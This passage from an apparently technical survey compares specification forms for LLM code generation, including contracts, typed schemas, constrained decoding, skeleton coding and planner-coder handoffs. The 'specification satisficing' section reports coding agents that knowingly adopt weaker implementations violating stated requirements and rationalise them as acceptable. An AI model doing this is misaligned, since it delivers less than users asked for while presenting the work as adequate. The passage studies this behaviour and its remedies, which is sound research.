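2. If the shelf holds too few, refuse the loan and change nothing.
3. Otherwise, subtract the number requested and report success.
```

Anyone who can read the request can read the plan, but only a person or another language model can judge whether code follows it. The plan also doesn't cover odd inputs, so a program that follows it literally will accept a request for −2 copies and add two books to the shelf.

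Structured prose restricts how the writer may build a sentence. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, dates from 2009 and ties each behaviour to a condition:

```
WHEN a reader requests at least 1 copy and no more than the shelf holds,
THE SYSTEM SHALL approve the loan and subtract the copies requested.
```

WHEN a reader requests more copies than the shelf holds,
THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the loan and leave the shelf unchanged.
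```

This is still prose, but every rule states its condition, so a careful reader can see that no rule covers a request for zero or fewer copies. A program may therefore do anything in those cases.

Gherkin, another kind of structured prose, describes single cases:

```
Given the shelf holds 5 copies
When a reader requests 2 copies
Then the loan succeeds
And 3 copies remain
```

People who don't program can read this, and an engineer can turn it directly into a test. With a second case added, the tests are:

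```
assert lend(5, 2) == (True, 3)
assert lend(5, 6) == (False, 5)
```

A computer checks these tests by running the function, and the TiCoder study found that users can often judge them too. But two tests specify only two outputs, so a function that subtracts 2 for every successful loan, whatever the reader requested, passes both.

An executable contract states a rule for all inputs:

```
assert shelf >= 0 and copies >= 1                   # precondition
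ok, left = lend(shelf, copies)
assert left == (shelf - copies if ok else shelf)    # postcondition
```

Most programmers can read this, and the computer evaluates it on every call, including calls no tester thought of. An error appears only when some call triggers it. The postcondition catches the function that always subtracts 2, but it accepts a function that refuses every loan, because that function never reports success and never changes the shelf. The formal clauses that Golatkar and colleagues give for their version have the same gap. They specify what must follow from a successful loan and from a refusal, but only the prose sentence above them covers when a loan must succeed.

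In Dafny, a logical contract could close the gap:

```
method Lend(shelf: nat, copies: nat) returns (ok: bool, left: nat)
  requires copies >= 1
  ensures  ok <==> copies <= shelf
  ensures  left == (if ok then shelf - copies else shelf)
```

Here `nat` means a whole number that is zero or more, and `<==>` means "if and only if". The first `ensures` clause rules out a function that refuses every loan. A programmer could have added the same clause in Python, but Dafny's verifier checks it before the program runs. However, fewer people can read Dafny than Python. Together the two clauses allow exactly one result for each input, but they still allow a very slow program. They also allow the wrong program if the contract omits part of the intent, such as a rule that the library never lends its last copy.

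A domain-specific language for lending rules, invented for this example, might need only one line:

```
lend(copies >= 1): allow when copies <= shelf, then shelf -= copies
```

A translator generates the function from the rule, so no coding model can misread it. The translator can also reject a rule with faulty syntax. A librarian could probably learn to read such rules. If the translator is correct, the program can be wrong only if the rule is wrong, for example because the writer typed `<` instead of `<=`. However, somebody has to design the language and build the translator, and users can express only what the designer provided for.

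Lahiri treats these levels as complementary. For example, tests can expose a bad postcondition, and postconditions can help find the invariants (properties that stay true as a program runs) that a full proof needs.

### Typed schemas with a translator

A typed schema offers some of the benefits of a domain-specific language without a new syntax. The model fills in a fixed list of fields, and deterministic code translates them into the final program, so the same fields always give the same output. Since no second model reads the specification, any error must lie in the fields or in the translation code.

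In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested this design on Joern, a tool for analysing source code. Joern builds a graph of a program's structure, the order in which its statements can run, and the paths that data takes through it. Users search the graph with CPGQL, a specialised query language that is rare in models' training data.

One example request is to "trace how user input reaches the database query in processOrder". The model answers in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The order of the fields doesn't matter:

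```
{
  "query_type": "data_flow",
  "output_columns": ["code", "lineNumber"],
  "source": { "kind": "parameter", "method": "processOrder" },
  "sink":   { "kind": "call", "name": "execute" }
}
```

The first field selects one of five kinds of query, and the second specifies that the output should include the code and line number of each step. The `source` field starts the path at a parameter of the function `processOrder`, and the `sink` field ends it at a call named `execute`. The translator picks its template for data-flow queries, inserts these names and sends the result to Joern, so the model never writes any CPGQL.

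The model still has to interpret the request. It has turned "user input" into a parameter of the function, which may or may not hold user input. The request doesn't mention `execute`, so the model had to infer that name from how Java programs usually contact databases. If this program's database call has a different name, the JSON will still be valid and the translator will convert it correctly, but the resulting query will be for the wrong call.

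Narasimhan wrote 20 search tasks over two Java projects and ran each task three times with four open-weight models from 2024. The study compared the schema with two alternatives. In one, the model wrote CPGQL directly, with a syntax guide and worked examples. In the other, an agent called analysis tools in a loop of up to ten steps. The table shows how often the results matched those of a correct query:

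| Model | Schema | Direct | Agent loop | Schema runs that executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.3% | 43.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.0% | 30.0% | no result | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.0% | 31.7% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 53.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B has no agent result because technical failures ruined 36 of its 60 runs.

The schema raised the large models' scores by 15 and 25 percentage points, but the small models' scores by only 3 to 5. The small models often produced output that broke the schema, so 35% and 47% of their runs failed. Of the runs that executed, 54% and 66% gave correct results, about the same as for the large models. This comparison may overstate the small models' ability, since they may have broken the schema more often on hard tasks. But it suggests that much of their difficulty was in following the schema.

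The two approaches also failed differently. When the models wrote CPGQL directly, at least 98% of the queries ran, but most returned wrong results. A broken schema, by contrast, produces an error that the system can detect.

For Qwen 2.5 72B, the schema's advantage came almost entirely from tasks that involved tracing the flow of data, where the model was right in 15 of 21 runs with the schema and 7 of 21 without it. On searches for structural features, it was right in 12 of 21 runs with the schema and 11 of 21 without it. On tasks that combined the two, it was right in 8 of 18 runs in both conditions. The schema has fields for the start and end of a data path, so it supplied the outline of the answer for tracing tasks. Narasimhan gives a similar explanation, that the schema makes writing a query more like choosing among options. The experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

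The agent loop did worst, although with Qwen 2.5 72B it used about eight times as many tokens as the schema approach. The schema approach solved every task that the agent loop solved. The agent loop's scores are less reliable than the others, however, because it gave its final answer as text, which is harder to compare with the output of a query.

The experiment used only twenty tasks, and repeating them adds little evidence because the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Newer models may also write CPGQL much better. The most important limit is that Narasimhan wrote the translator by hand to cover every task in the benchmark. Real users will sometimes ask for things that a translator can't express, and direct generation might still work in those cases. The results therefore support schemas mainly where a designer can list the kinds of request in advance.

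*Adaptive Self-improvement LLM Agentic System for ML Library Development* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit when models such as GPT-4o wrote machine-learning operations in STeP, another obscure language. STeP is designed for a new type of chip and was not in any model's training data. The users and the model exchanged structured records, and an ordinary code generator added the routine surrounding code. Given repeated attempts, a single model solved 16 of 26 tasks at least once with the structured form and 12 without it. The structured form made the wrong answers more varied and the correct ones slightly less varied. Variety among wrong answers helps only if the system can test many attempts and keep the one that works, as this system could.

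### Constrained decoding

Broken schemas have a technical remedy. A language model draws its output one token at a time. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break a given grammar, which is a set of rules for well-formed text, and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

```
p_C(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) / Z    if the grammar allows t
                = 0                    otherwise
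```

Z is the total probability of the tokens the grammar allows at that point. If the grammar describes the schema, any output the model finishes will fit the schema.

Fitting the schema doesn't make the content right. Suppose a field must hold a whole number, and the correct value is 2. A model begins its answer with `1` with probability 0.9 and with `2` with probability 0.1. After `1` it continues with `/2` 99% of the time, because its favoured answer is one half. After `2` it always stops. With these invented numbers, the probabilities are:

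| Output | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| `1/2` (invalid) | 0.891 | 0 |
| `1` (valid but wrong) | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| `2` (correct) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The grammar blocks `/2` only after the model has written `1`, so nearly all the probability of an invalid answer moves to a wrong answer that fits the schema. Without the constraint, the system could have detected an error 89% of the time and tried again, but now it receives a plausible number. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, identifies this as the main concern.

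Some researchers try to correct for this short-sightedness by sampling from the model's distribution over complete valid outputs. In the example, that would give `2` with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that exact sampling is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

The example also illustrates a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. They assume that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the grammar allows the correct answer y. If y has T tokens, then

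```
P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)  ≥  P(y)
```

Each Z is at most 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. In the example, every Z on the way to `2` equals 1, so the probability of the correct answer stays at 0.1. A stricter schema that required a single digit from 2 to 9 would raise it, because the grammar would block `1` at the start and the model would always answer `2`.

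Nguyen and colleagues call rules of this second kind validity constraints, as opposed to format constraints, which fix only the layout. They tested both on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the validity constraint required an answer of exactly four letters. Validity constraints gave more consistent gains, of up to 17.4%. Such a constraint works like a small specification because it adds a fact about the answer that rules out wrong outputs.

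### Whether required formats harm reasoning

A separate dispute concerns how answering in a fixed format affects a model's reasoning. It began when *Let Me Speak Freely* (2024) reported that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks but raise it on classification tasks, where the format narrows the possible answers. The software company dottxt replied the same year that the comparison was unfair.

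In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect some harm. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, a model that must answer within a finite output grammar, with no room for reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Letting the model write its reasoning first avoids this restriction.

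Lee and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when the prompt requests a format and when the decoder also enforces it. Six open models answered questions in maths, science and logic. They got 61.5% right in free form, 57.3% when the prompt requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced the format, so the request lowered accuracy more than the enforcement did. Most of the loss disappeared when the models answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format.

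Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. But when the decoder enforced XML on maths problems, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with remarks about how to proceed. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output had focused on JSON.

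*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found the opposite pattern on three open models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate), and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The effect evidently depends on the model, so it makes sense to measure it on the model intended for the task.

A loss of 25 points need not contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because the proof holds the reasoning fixed. If the grammar applies from the first token, the model has to fit its reasoning inside the format or leave it out, so the constraint can change the reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-4o mini was tested on hard maths problems. The model scored 34% when instructed to use JSON, but only 10% when the system forced it to answer through a function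 call. In practice, it then wrote only the arguments of the call, with no reasoning before them.

A specification writer is safest reasoning in free text first and filling in the schema afterwards. Many current models already reason before they answer, so they probably lose little by using a schema, although none of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to formats that affect only presentation. The Joern schema also restricts content, so their figures don't show whether its benefits outweigh any harm to reasoning.

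### Prose, scenarios, diagrams and graphs

The document layouts in the SpecFirst experiment differed by less than two points. Other experiments have compared forms that are further apart.

In *LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to generate the business logic of three whole systems. Each model received either a prose specification or Gherkin scenarios. Some versions also included a domain model, which briefly describes the system's classes and how they relate, or the function signatures (names and inputs) that software tools generate from a domain model. The models had one attempt at each version, with no feedback, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

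Adding a domain model or signatures to the prose made the largest difference. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed none of the tests with prose alone and 79.9% with a domain model added. Much of this gain probably came from the added information rather than its form, because the new code had to call existing functions that the prose alone didn't list. Calls to nonexistent functions made up 49% of all errors across the experiment.

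With a domain model or signatures included, Gherkin's test pass rate was 6.8% lower on average than that of prose, although Gherkin did better in 14 of 30 combinations of model, tool and system. The differences varied widely. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one modelling tool, replacing prose with Gherkin raised the pass rate from 79.9% to 99.1% on one system and lowered it from 73.0% to 25.7% on another. Gherkin's lower average is a little surprising, because each test corresponded to a Gherkin scenario, which should have favoured it. Because the comparison covered only three systems, it is stronger evidence that the best form varies than that prose is better.

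In *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026) report that plain language also performed best overall for software migration. They convert an old program into a neutral description and generate the new program from that, because direct translation from Python to C++, for example, can carry over Python habits that make poor C++. They compared plain-language descriptions with pseudocode, graphs and a compiler-style notation. Pseudocode may retain details of the old language, they suggest, while compiler notation is too low-level to convey the purpose of the code.

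This is weak evidence, because Grynets and colleagues gave no scores for the comparison and relied partly on a language model to judge the results. They still recommend keeping graphs alongside the prose, since a graph records which parts of a program depend on which and makes omissions easier to trace.

More explicit instructions aren't always better. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) wrote a protocol for a kindergarten maths tutor at four levels of formality, from a loose description to numbered steps, and measured how closely models followed it. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed it perfectly at the three most formal levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 at the third level but only 0.39 at the fourth and most explicit. The experiment covered only one short conversational protocol, but Golatkar and colleagues found a similar effect in their coding experiments.

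### Skeleton Coding

Most of the forms described so far specify a program's external behavior. Golatkar and colleagues argue that this is often an inefficient way to identify the right program, because the number of tests needed depends on the program's internal design. In NumPy, a Python library for arrays, most of the edge cases in the indexing rules follow from how arrays are stored in memory, so a specification can state that one design choice instead of listing many examples.

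They propose that users also supply a skeleton, which fixes the program's files, data types and function signatures but leaves the functions empty. They prove that two skeletons can each allow 2^d programs and yet need very different numbers of tests to find the right one. With the first, each test rules out a single program, so the search can take 2^d − 1 tests. With the second, each test rules out half of the wrong programs, so d tests are enough. For d = 10, the first skeleton can require 1,023 tests, while the second requires only 10.

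A skeleton also gives testers access to the steps inside a program. Golatkar and colleagues consider a chain of n steps in which each step reads one bit of input and passes one bit to the next. In the worst case they construct, testing only the final output takes 2^n tests, while testing the steps individually takes only 4n. For 20 steps, that is more than a million tests compared with 80. The difference is likely to be smaller in ordinary programs.

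The researchers compared three levels of detail. The lending library shows what each adds:

- Function stubs give only the signatures, such as that `lend` takes a title and a number of copies and returns true or false.
- Local contracts state what each function must do, for example that a successful loan reduces the available copies by the number lent.
- Global invariants state what several functions must keep true together, for example that available and lent copies always add up to the number the library owns.

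The third level catches errors that the second can miss. For example, a version of `lend` that takes books off the shelf but never records the loan satisfies the local contract above but breaks the invariant.

Golatkar and colleagues tested these forms with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.2. On 35 problems from SlopCodeBench, a set of long programming tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 71.7% with the task description alone to 89.2% with the best structural specification. On 13 Python libraries with disguised names, it rose from 29.0% to 74.2%. Specifications that described only external behaviour, whether as tests or in EARS, added at most 9.4 percentage points. Prose design documents also did worse than skeletons, even when the researchers expanded them to several times their original length.

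Structure helped even when the agent could run a working copy of the program. On 20 programs from ProgramBench, the average pass rate was 64.0% without a skeleton, 70.9% with local contracts and 73.7% with global invariants. The agent could in principle learn about any behaviour by running the copy, but it still had to think of the right inputs.

Pass rates fell, especially for the smaller models, when Golatkar and colleagues added further contracts that were correct but overly detailed. But the right amount of structure helped small models a great deal. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate rose from 21.1% to 79.5% on the Python libraries with global invariants, within about 8 points of the best result from the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly a twenty-sixth of the cost. The cost comparison excludes writing the specification.

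The main weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers generated every specification from a correct program, so each skeleton contained design decisions that already worked. A model that writes a specification from a user's request has no such program, and its design may be poor. The libraries are also public, so familiar function signatures might have helped a model recall the original code despite the disguised names.

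One experiment did require the agent to maintain its own skeleton. GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the ProgramBench programs over eight rounds and learned after each round which further tests it had failed. With a skeleton, it made 32% fewer calls to the original program and wrote code that was easier to maintain, but its final error rate was similar to the rate without one.

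## Whether the coding model follows the specification

The third premise in the case for specifications is that the coding model follows the specification it receives. The specification writer interprets the request, and the coding model then interprets the specification. Even if the specification is correct, the coding model may misread it, ignore part of it, or implement something weaker than its writer meant. In the SpecFirst experiment, 52% of the failures that the researchers examined by hand came from code that departed from a correct specification.

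### The planner-coder gap

In October 2025, Lyu and colleagues studied the handoff by rewording requests without changing their meaning. GPT-4o rephrased a sentence, added a closing sentence based on the rest of the description, split one sentence into two, or joined two into one. The researchers checked 500 of the rewritten requests by hand and judged that 99.2% kept the original meaning.

One study tested three multi-agent systems, MetaGPT, PairCoder and Self-Collaboration, each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. It took problems that a system had solved and searched for rewordings that made the system fail. If a rewording lowered the share of correct programs or changed the plan, the search kept it and reworded it again. A problem counted as a failure only when all ten attempts at one of its rewordings failed.

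The systems failed between 7.9% and 83.3% of the problems they had previously solved. PairCoder with GPT-4o failed the smallest share, on the beginner problems of MBPP. MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 failed the largest share, on competition problems, but it had solved only 15% of those before. These are worst-case figures because the search targeted harmful wordings, and someone who happens to phrase a request differently runs a much smaller risk.

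Two developers then sorted 150 of the failures by cause. In 113 of them, or 75.3%, they judged the plan logically correct but the code a poor implementation of it. Lyu and colleagues call this the planner-coder gap. Faulty logic in the plan explained another 15.3%, and ambiguity in the original request explained 9.3%. The 113 cases fell into five patterns:

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
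| Core concepts | 32.7% | The plan repeats "remove all duplicates" without defining a duplicate, and the code keeps one copy of each number |
| Condition judgments | 22.1% | The plan combines the signs and the sum of some numbers, and the code has no branch for zero |
| Edge cases | 19.5% | The plan mentions an empty substring but not the result it should give, and the code gets it wrong |
| Complex logic | 15.9% | The code fails to carry out "sort the coordinates of each row by columns" |
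| Relational phrases | 9.7% | The code misinterprets "at least as much as" |

Several of these examples point to a fault in the plan, although the name "planner-coder gap" suggests that the coding model is at fault. A plan that leaves "duplicates" undefined allows both readings, so a program that keeps one copy of each number satisfies it. The plan is incomplete, but the coding model followed it. The same is true of the empty substring. Only the misreading of "at least as much as" is clearly a failure to follow the plan. The 75.3% measures how often the handoff failed. Unlike the hand check of SpecFirst, it doesn't separate imprecise specifications from code that departs from them, and a coding model that followed plans more closely would prevent only some of these failures.

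### Explaining the plan and checking the code

Lyu and colleagues' repair adds a third agent, the monitor, between the planner and the coder. The monitor defines the plan's key concepts, explains phrases about quantity, splits complicated steps and works through three edge cases. It then checks the coder's program against the expanded plan and returns it if the two differ. The repaired systems also divide their ten attempts among the original request and two rewordings of it.

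With these changes, the systems solved between 40.0% and 88.9% of the problems on which they had failed. The researchers took the success rate without the repair to be zero, because the system had failed each of these problems ten times, though another unrepaired run might have solved a few by luck. They also ran a better test, repeating the whole search for failures on the repaired systems. It found 28.6% to 53.8% fewer failures in Self-Collaboration, and 85.7% fewer in the best case, PairCoder with GPT-4o on HumanEval.

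For Self-Collaboration with GPT-3.5, the repair fixed 83.9% of the failures attributed to the gap and 57.1% of those caused by faulty plans, but none of those caused by an ambiguous request. The information argument predicts this pattern, because the monitor can restore a detail that the plan dropped from the request but has no access to anything the user left out.

The most useful part of the repair differed between systems. MetaGPT writes abstract plans and gained most from having them explained. PairCoder chooses among several plans and already writes clearer ones, so it gained more from the rewordings. The code check alone gave about 40% of the full benefit.

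A monitor that compares code with a plan is less useful when the plan itself is wrong. Doan, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *CollabCoder*, address this by deciding after each failed test whether to revise the plan or the code. A debugging agent writes three analyses: one of the plan, one of the code, and one of how well the two match. It then scores each decision d:

```
score(d) = Σ_i  w_i · confidence_i(d) · consistency_i(d)
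```

Here w_i is the weight of analysis i, which is 0.4 for the plan and 0.3 for each of the others. Confidence measures how strongly an analysis supports the decision, and consistency measures how well the decision fits the other two analyses. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the system averaged 82.5% on four sets of basic problems. CodeSIM, the best existing system, averaged 80.2% and made slightly more model calls. However, a single model call produces all the scores, so one misunderstanding can affect all three analyses.

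### Ignored instructions in larger projects

A coding model has more instructions to miss when it builds a whole application. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *E2EDev*, a benchmark drawn from 46 real web applications, with 244 requirements and 703 tests that imitate a user typing, clicking and dragging. Four experts also examined 360 generated projects by hand.

Liu and colleagues attributed 44% of MetaGPT's failures to inconsistent code, such as missing files and syntax errors. In more than 43% of those cases, or about a fifth of all MetaGPT's failures, the programmer agent had ignored the file structure set by the architect agent. A file structure leaves little room for interpretation, so this is better evidence of disobedience than an undefined "duplicate". The syntax errors probably have a different cause. More than half involved malformed imports or unmatched tokens, which Liu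 and colleagues suspect happened because the programmer agent had to operate tools as well as write code, with instructions about tools outweighing those about code more than tenfold.

Other losses happened before the programmer agent started. MetaGPT's product manager agent was supposed to restate the user's requirements, but it repeatedly rewrote or compressed them. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT fully satisfied none of the requirements, while GPT-4o with a single prompt satisfied 46%. ChatDev, another multi-agent system, gave its programmer agent high-level guidance without the detailed requirements, and was one of the two methods that omitted the most requirements.

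The other was the single prompt, even though the model could read every requirement in it, so seeing the full request doesn't guarantee that a model will act on all of it. The multi-agent systems were clearly less likely to implement a requirement with the wrong logic, probably because they analysed the application's main components before coding.

### Plans written by a different model

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether coding models do best with plans they wrote themselves. In 27 of 44 comparisons, a coding model did at least as well with another model's plans as with its own, which suggests that models can use plans that aren't written in their own habitual style. The team used 175 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 smaller functions from Code2Bench, compared models within groups of similar size, and switched off the models' optional thinking modes.

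In nine of ten groups, the same planner was best for every coding model. This suggests that a plan's usefulness depends mostly on its text and little on how well the planner and coding model are matched.

A strong planner could raise a much smaller coding model to its own level. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench in Pass@1, the percentage of problems that a single program solves:

| Coding model | No plan | Own plans | GPT-5.6-Sol's plans |
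|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86 | 17.14 | 26.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 24.95 | 50.10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29 | not tested | 71.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 56.57 | 72.95 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | 66.86 |

Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.05 with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored 66.86 when it wrote both the plans and the code. That difference is only about seven problems, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored higher on Code2Bench, 41.17 to 38.40. The smaller Qwen model is competitive, but these results don't show that it follows plans better.

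The figure of 27 out of 44 also overstates how well plans from another model worked, because it compares them with the model's own plans. Across both benchmarks, 17 of 26 results with a model's own plans were lower than the same model's result with no plan. Compared with no plan, only 17 of the 44 cross-model pairs did at least as well. Most of these plans came from models no stronger than the one reading them, and the information argument gives little reason to expect such plans to help much.

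Bad plans lowered scores even though the coding model also received the original problem. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.29 to 50.86 with plans by its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. A model that ignored unhelpful plans would have stayed near 58, so in this sense the coding models were following their plans.

The coding model also needs skill to follow a plan. Given identical plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 72.95 and Gemma-3-4B scored 26.10. In at least 47% of attempts, Gemma-3-4B failed with a plan from which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a correct program. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve many of these problems unaided, so not every such plan was sufficient by itself. But a model can have a sound method and still fail to implement it, as one of Wang and colleagues' cases shows. Qwen3-8B planned to sort an array and use a counting formula to avoid listing every subsequence, but its code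 for this plan was wrong. Ministral-3-8B, which had failed to solve the problem alone, implemented the plan correctly.

### Why the two studies look so different

Lyu and colleagues describe the handoff as a fundamental weakness, while Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and coding can largely be separated. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Lyu and colleagues examined what caused a set of failures, while Wang and colleagues compared overall success rates and did not sort their failures by cause. A system can do well on average even if most of its remaining failures happen at the handoff.

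One difference between the studies is the information the coding model had. Wang and colleagues always supplied the original problem along with the plan, so the coding model could recover a definition the plan had omitted. Lyu and colleagues model the coder as working from the plan's steps alone, and attribute some failures to constraints that never reached it. In *E2EDev*, systems such as MapCoder, which keep repeating the original requirements, preserved more of the detail, which gives this explanation some support. But the single-prompt results show that access to the original request is only part of the explanation.

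The tasks also differed, mainly in how the researchers chose them. Both studies include competition problems, so difficulty can't explain the contrast. Lyu and colleagues examined only failures that a search had provoked, whereas Wang and colleagues used each problem as originally written. The original wording is precise, so a plan has fewer terms to make vague. Wang and colleagues also told their planner to preserve edge cases, which may have helped.

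Newer models probably also help. In the 2025 study, systems running on GPT-4o generally lost fewer problems than those running on GPT-3.5. But Wang and colleagues found that passing plans also worked between small models such as Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B, so the strength of the latest models can't be the whole explanation. Neither study gave the same coding model the same plans with and without the original request, which would have isolated the effect of seeing that request.

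### Specification satisficing

A coding model can also understand a requirement and still not meet it. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe agents that consider an option that meets a requirement and then choose a weaker one as good enough. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best.

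Let D be the task description and r a requirement in it. Let B be the agent's own premises at the moment it decides, including any conclusions it has drawn that D doesn't contain. An agent satisfices on r when three conditions hold:

1. It considers a choice that meets r according to D.
2. It commits to a different choice that does not meet r according to D.
3. It accepts this second choice, because the choice does meet r according to B.

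The third condition separates satisficing from an ordinary slip, because a satisficing agent has a reason for its choice. One example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to write a method that uses new data to repair the fields that had failed to convert "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement.

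The coding model's reasoning then raised the possibility that a failed field would lose its original error message if the new data didn't cover it. To keep the messages, the model chose to merge the new data with the entire original input, although this could overwrite good fields. Its reasoning described the result as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program passed 67 of 69 tests, so the task counted as a failure.

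Wang and Zhang looked for such choices in the 113 long programming tasks of DeepSWE. Just before the agent started to write code, they asked it where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from the description. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the replies reported satisficing in 61 tasks, or 54%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they did so in 105 tasks, or 93%. The agents gave four types of reason:

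| Reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

These figures probably overstate how often satisficing ends in faulty code. They count an agent's reports, given in answer to a question that invited them, and include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two other AI agents labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the labels the two disagreed on. Nobody checked whether each finished program broke the requirement in question. Some of the reasons may also have been good, since requirements sometimes conflict.

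Wang and Zhang's proposed remedy, SatisFix, suggests that the problem is nonetheless real. Its first message claims to be from the project's maintainers and says they may revise the task description and want to know where the agent would depart from it. The agent can then report a choice without calling it a mistake. The next message withdraws the claim, confirms that the task hasn't changed, and asks the agent to check each reported choice against the description.

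Over four runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, SatisFix raised the success rate on DeepSWE from 44.25% to 50.22%. Two established self-correction methods reached 46.24%, and a third, which checks the output against each requirement in turn, gave no improvement. In a single run without the pretended role, the rate was 43.4%, the same as in the unmodified agent's first run. That comparison rests on about seven tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

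More convincingly, the gain appeared mainly in the 61 tasks where the agent had reported satisficing. The success rate in those tasks was 55.7% with SatisFix and 47.1% without it, compared with 42.3% and 40.9% in the other 52 tasks. But asking an agent to reconsider many choices at once may do harm. When DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more choices in a task, its success rate was 44.4% with SatisFix and 54.2% without it.

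### Training a model to use specifications

All the remedies so far leave the coding model unchanged. In *SpecCoder*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write a specification and then write code from it. The specification has seven fields: background, required behaviour, inputs, outputs, test cases, external dependencies and additional notes.

The researchers trained the model in two stages, first on 13,532 examples, each containing a request, a specification and a program. GPT-4o wrote the specifications and programs. The researchers kept an example only if the program passed its tests and a second model judged the three parts consistent.

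The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. The stage combined two exercises. In one, the model wrote a specification and a program, and 60% of the reward depended on the tests and the rest on using the right format and compiling. In the other, it saw a specification and two programs and had to choose the one that passed more tests. Training moved from easy examples to hard ones and then mixed them.

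Neither reward directly measures whether the code follows the specification. A program that ignored the specification but passed every test would receive the full reward. Any improvement in how well the code follows the specification has to come indirectly, because a good specification makes the tests easier to pass.

To find out whether the seven-field form was worth having, Li and colleagues trained the same model on other formats. The scores are percentages of problems solved on three sets of competition problems:

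| Training format | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 16.6 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Free-form reasoning, then code | 17.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Step-by-step plan, then code | 16.8 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Specification, then code | 17.2 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Specification, then code, with the choosing exercise | 18.6 | 9.1 | 14.7 |

Only the first four rows can be compared fairly, because the last adds the choosing exercise. On APPS and CodeContests, the three formats that put text before the code score nearly the same. On xCodeEval, the specification beats free-form reasoning by 2.4 points, or about seven problems out of 300, but the margins of error are around three points. The choosing exercise helped more consistently. Two researchers who didn't know which method had produced each sample also rated how well the code matched the text before it. The fully trained model scored 4.48 out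 of 5, compared with 3.52 for plans and 3.35 for free-form reasoning.

A model could write a specification and matching code independently, so ratings of consistency don't prove that the code depends on the specification. Li and colleagues therefore altered the specification after the model had written it and left the request in place. They emptied the specification, removed one field, changed some of its constraints, or replaced it with the specification of another problem.

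Every alteration lowered the scores, but an empty specification usually lowered them less than a partial or wrong one. On xCodeEval, substituting another problem's specification cut the success rate from 14.7% to 1.4%, and on APPS, altering the constraints cut it from 18.6% to 13.2%. In the choosing exercise, the model picked the correct program 91% of the time with the proper specification, 68% with an empty one, 60% with one field missing and 49% with altered constraints, which is no better than guessing.

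This experiment is some of the clearest evidence that a coding model can follow a specification, since the model did so even when the request contradicted the specification. But the result for missing fields suggests that the model treated the specification as complete and paid less attention to the request. Training a model to rely on specifications therefore makes their quality matter more. The experiment used one small model from 2024, and stronger models may be better at noticing the contradiction.

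### Training the planner and coder together

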